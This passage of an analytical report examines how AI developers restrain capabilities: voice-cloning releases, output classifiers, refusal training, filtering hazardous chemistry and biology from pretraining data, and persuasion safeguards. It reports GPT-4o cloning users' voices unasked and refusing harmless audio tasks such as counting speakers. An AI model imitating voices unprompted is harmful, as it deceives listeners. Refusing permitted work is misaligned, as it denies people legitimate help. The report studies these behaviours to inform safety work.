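Kyutai's argument for the small model is common in debates about open releases. The harm a release adds is only the harm that would not have occurred without it. If a fraudster can already download CSM and get an equally good clone, a second model of the same quality gives them nothing new, and withholding the second model would only deprive honest users. eWeek's *Meet Pocket TTS* gives the example of someone with the nerve disease ALS who records their voice before it deteriorates, using their own laptop and without sending the recording to a company.

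For a single release, this is a good argument if the older system is a substitute for the new one, which voice similarity alone can't establish. A system's usefulness for fraud also depends on how fast it responds, what computer it needs, which languages it supports and how often it gets words wrong. Kyutai TTS trailed CSM on English similarity but made about half as many word errors, and no other system in the table matched its French clones. Someone choosing a baseline can nearly always find a measure on which the new model is unremarkable. A 100-million-parameter model that clones voices on a laptop might score no higher than its predecessors and still make cloning available to many more people.

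It also matters whether the existing system is open, because a company can control who uses a hosted model but not who uses an open one, even if the two are equally capable.

The argument works differently when every developer uses it. If each released a cloning model only when it scored no higher than the best open model, the best score would never rise. But if one developer ignored the rule and released a higher-scoring open model, the limit would rise for all the others, who could then match that score without breaking the rule.

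In practice the rule is looser, because "in line with" allows some margin. If the best open model scores 75% and each developer accepts up to 3 points more than the current best, five releases in a row can raise the score to 90%, and each developer could truthfully say that its model was about as good as existing ones. To avoid this drift, developers could compare new models with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model on a given date, or with a fixed level of danger, measured, for example, by how often a clone fools the person's relatives.

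The argument also applies only to developers acting alone. If ten developers publish equally good cloning models, each can correctly say that withholding its own would make no difference, but fraud would be harder if all ten withheld theirs. Each new release also gives other developers less reason to hold back.

The baseline has moved quickly. In January 2026, the month Pocket TTS came out, the programmer Simon Willison wrote about Qwen3-TTS, which was released under a permissive license with a voice-cloning demonstration that ran in the browser. Two months later, the *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026) reported that its model had the highest similarity of the open models it compared. By August, the model in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* scored 0.041 higher than Qwen3-TTS on average across the three verification networks. These gains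 come from different tests and can't be added together, but a model that seemed unremarkable against CSM in 2025 would be compared with stronger models a year later.

The August result is also evidence of spillover. The developers started from a general model that generates video with sound and, as the title states, added a single layer for cloning. The resulting system copied voices more closely than six competing systems, though it got more words wrong. The developers credit what the general model had already learned about sound. If they are right, a laboratory that trains a general model can come close to building a voice cloner without intending to.

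### Withheld encoders and vetted customers

With its speech model MegaTTS 3, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, made nearly the same choice as Kyutai. It withheld the encoder "for security issues", according to the model card. Researchers could submit clips of up to 24 seconds, and ByteDance promised to return the encoded versions after checking the voices. In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, a user called twpc objected that outsiders could help find and fix weaknesses if they had the whole system. According to the page *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning*, outsiders have since made a replacement encoder, and cloning with the model is now publicly available.

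That outcome shows a weakness in withholding an encoder. The published part of the model can still speak in a new voice if it is given a description of that voice, so the protection lasts only until somebody reconstructs the encoder that produces the description. A replacement encoder would have nothing to control in a model that had never learned to vary its voice.

The French company Mistral followed the same pattern in March 2026 with Voxtral TTS. It left the encoder out of the public files, so trying to clone a voice produces an error message, as vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* documents. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* reports that customers can get other voices only through Mistral's own platform, and that Mistral's model won 68.4% of the time against ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 in a comparison of voice cloning. Because Mistral sells cloning,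 it has a commercial reason to keep it out of the free version, so the missing encoder doesn't prove that the motive was safety. Mistral's *Voxtral TTS* page lists the model as deprecated since October 31, 2026, with Voxtral Mini TTS 3 as the replacement.

OpenAI restricts access to Custom Voices, its voice-cloning service, which creates a voice for a company's telephone agent or brand character. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) promised "increased faithfulness to the original sample" from OpenAI's new models, but limited Custom Voices to eligible customers "to ensure safe use of this technology".

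OpenAI limits Custom Voices to a small set of customers, citing safety, but it does not hold back the capability itself. It is improving the score that reflects how convincing a clone is, and advertising the improvement. Restricting access may well be the better policy, since a vetted business gets an accurate voice and OpenAI can cut off a customer who misuses it. But if the vetting fails, an impostor gets the best clone OpenAI can make.

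### Designing voice transfer out

A Google team went further in 2021 by building a speech translator that could keep a speaker's voice but could not imitate another person's. The original Translatotron, from 2019, translated speech directly into speech in another language and used a separate voice encoder to keep the speaker's voice. If a user gave that encoder a recording of somebody else, the translation would come out in that person's voice. In *High-Quality, Robust and Responsible Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation*, Jia and Ramanovich (2021) called this ability powerful but a concern for a product, because it could be used to make fake recordings.

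Translatotron 2 has a single encoder for both what the speaker says and how the speaker sounds, so there is no second input for another person's voice. The team trained the model on pairs of recordings in which the same voice speaks both languages, for instance Spanish and English, so it learns to make the output voice sound like the input voice. Too few people are fluent enough in both languages to record such pairs at scale, so the team used a voice-cloning model to generate the English half of each pair.

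The restriction seems to have done little harm to the system's ability to preserve a speaker's voice. In *Translatotron 2*, Jia, Ramanovich and colleagues (2021) had people rate how closely the voice in the translation resembled the original speaker's on a five-point scale. Translatotron 2 averaged 2.33. The synthetic recordings it had learned from averaged only 2.55, so most of the shortfall from 5 came from the cloning model that made them. The original Translatotron scored 2.30 when the team retrained it in the same way, and 1.85 in its 2019 version. With some extra training, Translatotron 2 could also switch voices when the speaker changed in the middle of a recording.

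Someone could still play a recording of another person to the translator and get an English translation in that person's voice. But to fabricate a statement this way, a forger would first need a recording in which the person seems to make it, and would then have little need for the translator.

This is the most precise restraint discussed here because it blocks the dangerous behavior without weakening the useful one. It depends on the fact that, in translation, the listener should hear the voice of the person speaking. The same design would not work for a text-to-speech system, which has no speaker to imitate. Google still had a voice-cloning model in its laboratory, but it designed the system so that users could not access that capability.

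### A model that imitated its users unasked

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports rare cases in testing in which the model, without being asked, answered in a voice that emulated the user's.

OpenAI did not explain the cause, but it may lie in how such models learn. GPT-4o handles text, images and sound in a single network. A model trained to predict how a recording continues learns that the voice usually stays the same. *MiMo-Audio* (2025), a general speech model, keeps a speaker's identity and timbre when it continues a short clip, along with background noise and laughter, and its developers attribute this to general training on large amounts of speech. In a spoken conversation, the most recent voice is the user's, so a model that briefly mistakes whose turn it is might continue in that voice.

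OpenAI could not remove GPT-4o's ability to imitate voices, because Advanced Voice Mode, the spoken version of ChatGPT, depends on it. The model's instructions include a sample of an approved voice, and the model learned in post-training to answer in the voice of that sample, which is the same ability an impostor would use. OpenAI compared the risks with those of Voice Engine, its earlier system for generating speech.

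OpenAI limited GPT-4o's imitation of voices in two ways. In post-training, it used only voices it had created with actors as examples of correct answers. It also built a classifier that checks the audio while GPT-4o is speaking and cuts off the answer if the voice is not the chosen one. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and 96% of its alarms in English were correct (95% in other languages).

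These figures are good, but OpenAI did not state how many test clips they were based on. If the clips included 300 deviations and the classifier caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. False alarms are also likely to make up a larger share of all alarms in everyday use than in the tests, because real deviations are so rare. OpenAI acknowledged that the system might end some conversations unnecessarily when people spoke languages other than English.

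GPT-4o is the clearest example of spillover because it sometimes cloned voices without being asked, though it wasn't trained to do so. Opus 5 looked for software flaws only when someone asked it to. The classifier addressed GPT-4o's unrequested voice cloning, which a promise not to train the model for that skill would not have done.

### Why declining to name someone is a refusal

The same neural network can help to imitate people and to recognize them. Google's original Translatotron copied speakers' voices using an encoder from speaker verification, which was built to tell people apart. The encoder's embeddings can also identify an unknown speaker. A system compares the embedding of the unknown voice with those of known people and returns the closest match. Face recognition works in much the same way, with photographs instead of recordings.

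A general chatbot has no such collection unless someone connects it to one, but it may have learned to associate some voices and faces with names if it trained on enough recordings and photographs of public figures, which often come with captions. It also needs much of the same perception for its normal work, since recognizing an accent or emotion and describing a photograph require attention to fine details of voices and faces. Developers who want these abilities can't easily train a model to ignore what makes people distinguishable.

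OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse when asked who is speaking, unless the words themselves give the answer. If an unknown person recites "four score and seven years ago", the model should name Abraham Lincoln as the source of the quotation, but it should refuse to identify a celebrity reading a random sentence. In tests, the released version correctly refused 98% of the time, up from 83% for an early version, and properly answered 83% of legitimate requests, up from 70%.

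Neither number measures how well GPT-4o can recognize a voice. A model that could identify thousands of people and one that could identify nobody would both score 98% if they declined equally often. To measure the capability, a tester would need a version of GPT-4o without refusal training, similar to the model Anthropic uses for its cyber tests, and a set of voice recordings labeled with the speakers' names.

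*A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an outside evaluation, tested an October 2024 version of the model on a large collection of audio tasks. The model declined to identify speakers. When asked only whether two clips had the same speaker, how often it refused varied greatly between datasets. The researchers suspect that the wording of the instructions or the quality of the sound caused this variation. GPT-4o also refused to count the speakers in a recording, although a count reveals nobody's identity. The researchers did not try to get around the safeguards, and they concluded that the refusals make the model's true abilities hard to assess.

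Such inconsistency is typical of a learned refusal. If the model could not compare voices, a change of wording might produce more wrong answers, but it probably wouldn't make the model start declining. The results don't prove that GPT-4o is good at the task, though. Lin and colleagues also found that it declined tasks that seemed merely too hard for it, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it not to guess.

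The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that describes the clothes and expression of a person in a photograph but won't name them. The chatbot is following a rule about names, which the developer can change without training the model further on faces. The developer could allow it to name historical figures, or let a blind user register friends and family who have agreed to be identified.

For private individuals, the database of faces a product uses probably matters more than the chatbot's behavior. Few of them appear in training data often enough for a model to learn their names, so a product that identifies strangers on the street, as in Meta's plans for face recognition, needs such a database. A developer can limit it to people who have consented, much as Kyutai did with its library of voices in 2025. This limit works only if users cannot add entries themselves, and Pocket TTS now lets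 users add voices.

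## What happens when hazardous chemistry and biology are left out of training?

Kyutai could withhold voice cloning because the skill depended on a separate piece of software. A language model's knowledge of chemistry and biology can't be withheld this way, because the model learns it from text scattered across millions of documents. To leave out the dangerous part, a developer has to filter that text before training, or train the model so that the knowledge collects in a few parameters and then delete them. In experiments on small models, both methods weaken knowledge of the chosen subject with little effect on unrelated ones. But most of these experiments concern biology or medicine, and there are reasons to expect chemistry to be harder.

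### From a definition to a trained model

The developer first has to define the hazardous subject. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* with a "constitution", a set of rules describing harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

A classifier then scores every document in the training data by how likely it is to be hazardous. The team compared six kinds of classifier, from a simple search for listed names to a prompt that asks Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the document. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. Sonnet reached an F1 of 0.96, but running it on the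 whole training corpus would have cost too much, so the team chose a much smaller fine-tuned model that reached 0.94.

Next, the developer picks a cut-off and deletes every document that scores above it. Chen and colleagues replaced the deleted text with more from a larger pool, so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of examples. Finally, the developer compares the two models on the forget domain and the retain domain. The most informative part of the retain domain is the material closest to the hazard, such as ordinary chemistry, because a filter that removes too much harms performance there first.

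A good classifier score can't replace training and comparing the models, even though that is expensive. Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents, so they tested their classifiers on artificial ones that Sonnet wrote by answering harmless and hazardous science questions. When they added the Sonnet-based classifier as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

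### What the cut-off trades away

In an invented example, a developer has a million chemistry documents, of which 10,000 are hazardous, and a classifier that scores each one for hazard from 0 to 1. A cut-off of 0.9 catches 70% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the ordinary ones. Lowering it to 0.5 raises these shares to 90% and 1%, and lowering it to 0.2 raises them to 98% and 5%.

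| Cut-off | Hazardous documents removed | Hazardous documents missed | Ordinary documents lost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 990 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.2 | 9,800 | 200 | 49,500 | 17% |

Lowering the filter's cut-off from 0.9 to 0.5 removes about 4.5 ordinary documents for each additional hazardous one, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 removes almost 50. The filter still keeps 95% of ordinary chemistry at the lowest cut-off, but the 5% it removes consists of the documents that most resemble the hazardous ones, perhaps on industrial safety, the treatment of poisoning or drug design.

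Real classifiers have the same trade-off. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* has a precision of only 44% at 98% recall, so more than half of what it flags is harmless.

A filter that misses few documents can still let a fact through if many documents repeat it. If 50 documents contain the same fact and the filter independently has a 98% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. At a 90% catch rate, it is over 99%. A surviving copy isn't always a failure, because a model may not learn a fact it sees only once. But larger models tend to learn more from fewer examples, so a filter that is good enough for a small model may not be for a large one.

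### Anthropic's experiment with whole documents

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, with and without the filter, and gave them multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. With a cut-off of 0.939, the filtered model scored 30.8%, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered one. Guessing among four answers gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The team found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology, although the mathematics results were noisy.

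The reduction of a third was small in absolute terms. If each model had either learned an answer or guessed at random, 33.7% accuracy means that the unfiltered model had learned about 12% of the answers, and 30.8% means that the filtered model had learned about 8%. The unfiltered model, which the team describes only as medium-sized, had learned little to begin with. The result shows that a filter can have a selective effect, but it gives little evidence about whether the effect would be large enough in a model that has learned most of the answers.

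The team also reports a single score for all hazardous subjects, so a large drop in biology and none in chemistry could produce the same 33%. The control questions have the same problem, since they combine ordinary chemistry and biology.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Anthropic's result as similar to his own, but added in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that such positive findings were hard to reconcile with negative ones from OpenAI.

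### Removing words instead of documents

A long article on farming might contain two sentences about a disease. A filter that works on whole documents must either discard the article or keep those sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests removing individual tokens instead. The models were too small to show meaningful results on real dangers, so the researchers used medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the neighboring subject to protect.

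They needed to label every token as medical or not, but a word like "virus" (their example) can be medical in one sentence and not in another. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features people can describe in words. They found about 600 features related to medicine and marked the tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, along with neighboring tokens that activated at least one. Running this on the entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to predict the labels. It uses the text on both sides of a token and reached an F1 of 0.894 on web documents.

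Rathi and Radford tried two ways of using the labels. In masking, the model still reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical word with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

They express the result as a compute slowdown, meaning how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, removing tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, compared with around 30 times for removing documents. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on other subjects.

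Prediction error falls very slowly as compute grows, so a 7,000-fold slowdown makes the model far less than 7,000 times worse. For illustration, if error were proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, a 7,000-fold slowdown would raise it by 56% (7,000^0.05 is about 1.56) and a 30-fold slowdown would raise it by 19%.

The slowdown grew with each increase in model size. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in other subjects and offers an explanation. Small models improve at every subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which they can learn from any text. Larger models have already learned that, so more of their improvement comes from knowledge of the subject itself, which a filter can remove. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models also followed this pattern.

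But the trend measures how far a filtered model falls behind an unfiltered model of the same size, and someone planning an attack cares about how capable the model is in absolute terms. Roland and colleagues point out that bigger models are still better at the forgotten subjects by that measure. Suppose a developer used 100,000 times as much compute as Rathi and Radford's largest model, and the slowdown stayed at 7,000-fold. The filtered model would then be about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 14 times the compute of theirs. This probably overestimates the filtered model's ability, since the slowdown was still rising. Nobody can tell from models of this size how weak a filtered frontier model would be.

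The experiment did answer a common objection, that a model has to know a dangerous subject to recognize and refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The researchers think this model only had to learn to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The model trained on filtered documents did much worse and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

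### Collecting the knowledge where it can be deleted

A developer that filters hazardous chemistry and biology out of its training data has to train a second model if it also wants a complete version for vetted scientists. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a technique for controlling which parts of a network learn from which text. Methods based on this technique produce both versions from one training run.

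During training, an algorithm computes a gradient for each parameter, which indicates how to change the parameter to reduce the model's error. Gradient routing multiplies these signals by a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form, the update for parameter *j* on text *x* is

θ*ⱼ* ← θ*ⱼ* − η · *mⱼ*(*x*) · *gⱼ*(*x*)

where *g* is the gradient, η is the size of the step and *m* is the mask. If *m* is 0 for the shared parameters whenever the text is hazardous, only the parameters set aside for that subject can learn from it. After training, the developer deletes them.

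Cloud and colleagues tested an alternative to filtering on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands stood in for the forbidden subject. The researchers added neurons to the model, directed what it learned from certain words in those stories into the new neurons, and then deleted those neurons. When only some of the forbidden stories were labeled, this method worked better than filtering.

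They attribute this advantage to an effect they call absorption. In another experiment, they directed only the word "California" to one position in the model's internal activity, but related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with it. Once part of a network specializes in a subject, it seems to attract similar material, including documents that a classifier missed.

Shilov and colleagues used a stricter version to train a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Biology made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another) and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology. After they deleted these, the model was worse at biology than either of two filtered models with the same general ability. Reaching a given level of general knowledge took roughly 5 to 6% more compute.

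Restricting a model's knowledge of biology can also weaken its chemistry, as the two filters in this comparison show. The narrow filter removed only articles labeled as biology, while the broad one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science because they contain some biology. The broad filter weakened the model's knowledge of biology further, but it also made the model worse at those neighboring subjects. Shilov and colleagues' own method removed more biology knowledge than the broad filter did and preserved more of the neighboring subjects.

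They also measured how much knowledge leaks into the shared parameters when labels are missing. In a model trained on English and Spanish stories, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. Spanish is an easy case because its words rarely appear in English stories, whereas hazardous chemistry shares much of its vocabulary with the rest of chemistry.

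Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their 800-million-parameter model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language, which stood in for specialized code. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run gives 16 versions of the model. Filtering would require a separate run for each version. The modules added at most 10% to the active parameters in the layers that contained them, and the model performed similarly to an ordinary one on general text.

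The shared parameters still learned from about half of the batches of specialized text, so the subjects were not completely isolated in their modules. This was done because freezing the shared parameters for every such batch makes the model less competent when a module is on. Even so, switching a module off weakened the model's ability in that subject about as much as filtering the subject out of the training data did.

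The difference between the methods appeared when the researchers removed half of the labels. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match its performance, so 1.0 means no loss. On subjects the models were supposed to forget, where lower is better, the filtered model scored 0.85 and the modular one 0.60. However, the researchers removed the labels at random, while a real classifier probably misses particular kinds of documents, such as those with unusual wording. The modules might absorb these less effectively. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open problem.

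A score of 0.60 also means that the model predicts the forbidden text as well as an ordinary model that has completed 60% of its training. This number is not comparable to the 7,000-fold slowdown, because the two studies use different baselines. Roland and colleagues compare a model with earlier stages of a single training run, while Rathi and Radford compare a model with much smaller ones. The studies also cover different subjects and use labels of different quality.

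Anthropic has not applied the modules to any production model and may never do so, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, with only one training run at each of the two largest sizes. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could complete a task. They also don't know whether post-training would undo the separation.

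### Which released models had text removed

OpenAI has filtered the training data of at least one open-weight language model, gpt-oss. The model's card, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), states that the company "filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training, especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The card refers to a CBRN filter, a label that includes chemistry, but it emphasizes biology. The quoted statement doesn't give a cut-off or the share of documents removed. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies avoid revealing such details because of competition and copyright concerns.

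Specialized biology models have clearer exclusions. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The exclusion does not cover viruses that infect only bacteria. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. This made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but had little effect on its predictions for other proteins.

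These developers could exclude data by biological category. A protein database records which organism each sequence comes from, so a developer can remove a whole group of viruses without using a classifier to judge whether each entry is dangerous. Chemistry has no equally convenient category to filter by, because the same substance can be an industrial material or a weapon depending on its purity, quantity and intended use, and a document about it may mention none of these.

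### Can a model be good at chemistry without the hazardous part?

Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 5 show the problem in a model that people use. The company announced a gain of 10.2 points on organic chemistry, the study of carbon compounds, which is the basis of most drug development. It also treats the model as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic is therefore improving the model's ability in a useful science while already considering the model hazardous in a neighboring area. The gain doesn't prove that better organic chemistry made the model more dangerous, because the company's judgment about weapons also covers biology and isn't a score that can be compared with the 10.2 points.

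Whether a filter could separate hazardous chemistry from legitimate chemistry depends on what someone misusing the model needs from it. Some of that is specific information, which a developer could remove while leaving general chemistry alone. The rest is skill, such as predicting how a reaction will go, working out why it failed or purifying the product. A chemist developing a medicine needs the same skills, and a model can learn them from texts that never mention weapons. Similarly, Opus 5 got better at finding software flaws largely because it got better at programming.

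The evidence from other subjects is moderately encouraging. Rathi and Radford lowered medical exam scores nearly to chance with only a slight loss in biology, though many medical facts, such as doses and diagnoses, are of little use elsewhere in biology. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, overly aggressive filtering mainly harmed knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology, which suggests that these subjects overlap with the hazardous material. The cut-off that spared those subjects also left most of the hazardous knowledge in place.

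A direct test would filter only hazardous chemistry at several cut-offs and measure hazardous and ordinary chemistry knowledge separately at each one. The two would be separable if the hazardous score fell sharply before the ordinary score changed. If both scores fell together, a developer would have to choose between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping ordinary chemistry. The models would need to be large enough to do well at chemistry without the filter, because filtering can't lower a score much if it is already low. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous capabilities may be impossible to separate cleanly from general knowledge by any method.

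### Looking up or working out what is missing

Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but the model can still use information it reads afterward. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model did this, and Shilov and colleagues expect theirs to do the same. If the missing facts are in published papers, a model with a search tool and a good grasp of ordinary chemistry may be able to find and apply them.

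Filtering can make misuse harder even when users can give the model the missing material to read. In an online discussion of Roland and colleagues' method, one participant noted that the developer of a closed model can monitor what the model reads and step in before it gives dangerous instructions. Learning a field such as virology from supplied material might also require the model to read millions of tokens, which takes time and money. The argument is weaker if the user needs only a few missing facts, and it doesn't apply to a downloaded model, which the developer cannot monitor.

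A capable model might also reconstruct missing facts by reasoning. If it understands the general principles, it starts well ahead of the people who first discovered those facts, but they relied on experiments. A model can often check its own guesses in mathematics or programming, whereas a plausible idea about a chemical reaction may be wrong in ways that only a laboratory would reveal. Without a reliable account to learn from, the model may produce several convincing answers and not know which is right.

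The filtering experiments provide little evidence on whether a strong model could recover the missing facts by reasoning or searching, because they used small models and mostly tested them on predicting text or choosing an answer without working through the problem. A more realistic test would give a strong filtered model plenty of time to reason, first without a search tool and then with one. If it matched an unfiltered model only when it could search, the developer could concentrate on monitoring searches. If it caught up by reasoning alone, removing the facts would have achieved little, and the developer would have to remove some of the general chemistry as well or rely on blocking the model's answers.

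## Has anyone chosen not to make models more persuasive?

No major AI developer appears to have announced that it avoids training its models to persuade, although Anthropic has announced this kind of restraint for cyber tasks. OpenAI has rules against political manipulation, Google DeepMind has set a danger threshold for it, and Anthropic tests whether its models could run an influence campaign. These measures restrict how people use the skill or help detect when it becomes dangerous, but they don't change how the models are trained. Filtering the training data would not help much, because persuasive arguments need the same facts and clear writing as good explanations and so can't be separated out as easily as documents on hazardous biology.

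### What counts as persuasion

Researchers measure persuasion as a change in what people say they believe, or in what they do, compared with a control group. In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assign some of them to talk with a model that argues for the statement and the rest to a neutral conversation or none, then ask everyone again:

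effect = average agreement after persuasion − average agreement in the control group

The control group accounts for shifts that have other causes, such as seeing the same question twice. An effect of 10 percentage points could come from everyone moving from 40 to 50 or from a few people moving a long way, so it doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

Whether persuasion is manipulative depends on how it changes someone's mind. Accurate statistics and lies can raise a model's persuasion score equally. Some persuasion is also welcome. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) mentions research from Cornell and MIT in which chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. Making models less persuasive would probably make them worse at this too.

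Engagement is different again, because it measures how long people keep talking. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared a normal chatbot with one that had to write short, slow replies. Conversations were almost equally long, at 6.5 and 6.4 exchanges, but the restricted chatbot moved opinions 4.2 points less.

### What OpenAI has promised

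The closest thing to a promise about training concerns engagement. OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the Spec also commits the company to optimizing answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". A model could meet that standard and still get better at changing minds. In the same post, OpenAI says it tries to keep training recipes out of the Spec, so the lack of a promise there about persuasion training doesn't prove much.

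The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does restrict manipulation. One of the company's "red lines" is that it will not allow people to use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. A more detailed rule, which neither users nor business customers can override, forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. The model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate, but it should refuse to write a letter that exploits a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

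One of OpenAI's examples is a father of two who tells the model about himself and asks it to change his mind about a candidate. The model should offer relevant information and general arguments for the other side, without tailoring them to him. If it tailored its arguments, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

This is refusal training, as OpenAI's reason for the rule shows: "As our models' persuasion capabilities advance, we are taking a cautious approach". The company expects the skill to grow and limits the help its models give with it. The limit isn't perfectly reliable. *SpecEval* (2025), which audited 16 models against their developers' published rules, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an average score of 79%, but the model did worse on several important rules, including the one on political manipulation.

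In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model that persuaded people by frightening them would violate this value, and so, arguably, would one that gave them more claims than they had time to check.

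The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec is still about behavior. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, found the red lines unchanged and considers the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice.

### Why OpenAI stopped testing for persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles potentially catastrophic risks, once included persuasion among the risks to assess before releasing a model. OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk.

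In February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes long reports. It kept the underlying model out of its API, which other companies use to build on its models, while it reconsidered its approach to persuasion risks. This was an access restriction, since ChatGPT subscribers could already use the model. OpenAI began offering deep research models through the API that summer.

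By then, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework. In April 2025, it announced that it would stop assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, Goldman and Kahn reported. Instead, it would restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and watch for violations. The same update let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

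Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming so persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a Brookings fellow, argued that it ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading a risk "just as AI systems seem to be inching up on" it. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral and suggested that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for regulation or for its usage rules.

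An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision. The researcher thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with persuasion, because it is harder to test before release than other risks and less clearly harmful than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

The point about testing is partly right. A persuasion test needs people, while software can check overnight whether an attack worked. In the 2026 experiments, each group of human persuaders held roughly a thousand conversations, and the estimated gap between them and AI still had a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Cutting that to half a point would take roughly nine times as many conversations. But a company checking for danger doesn't need that much precision when the effects are around 10 points.

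Dropping the persuasion test made OpenAI less likely to notice if ordinary training was making its models more persuasive. Enforcing its terms of service may catch a campaign that uses a model for propaganda, but it doesn't show whether a new model is better at propaganda than the old one.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists capabilities that call for extra safeguards. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. It governs what the company does once a model is that dangerous, but doesn't commit the company to avoiding training that would make a model more persuasive.

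### What training for persuasion adds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best estimate of what a developer gives up by not optimizing a model for persuasion. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. Each model was instructed to argue for a set position using one of eight randomly chosen strategies.

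Talking with a model was more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. About 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

To isolate the effect of model size, the researchers gave a set of open models the same basic chat training. Each tenfold increase in computing power used for pretraining added 1.83 points. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, size had no clear effect, probably because differences in post-training obscured it.

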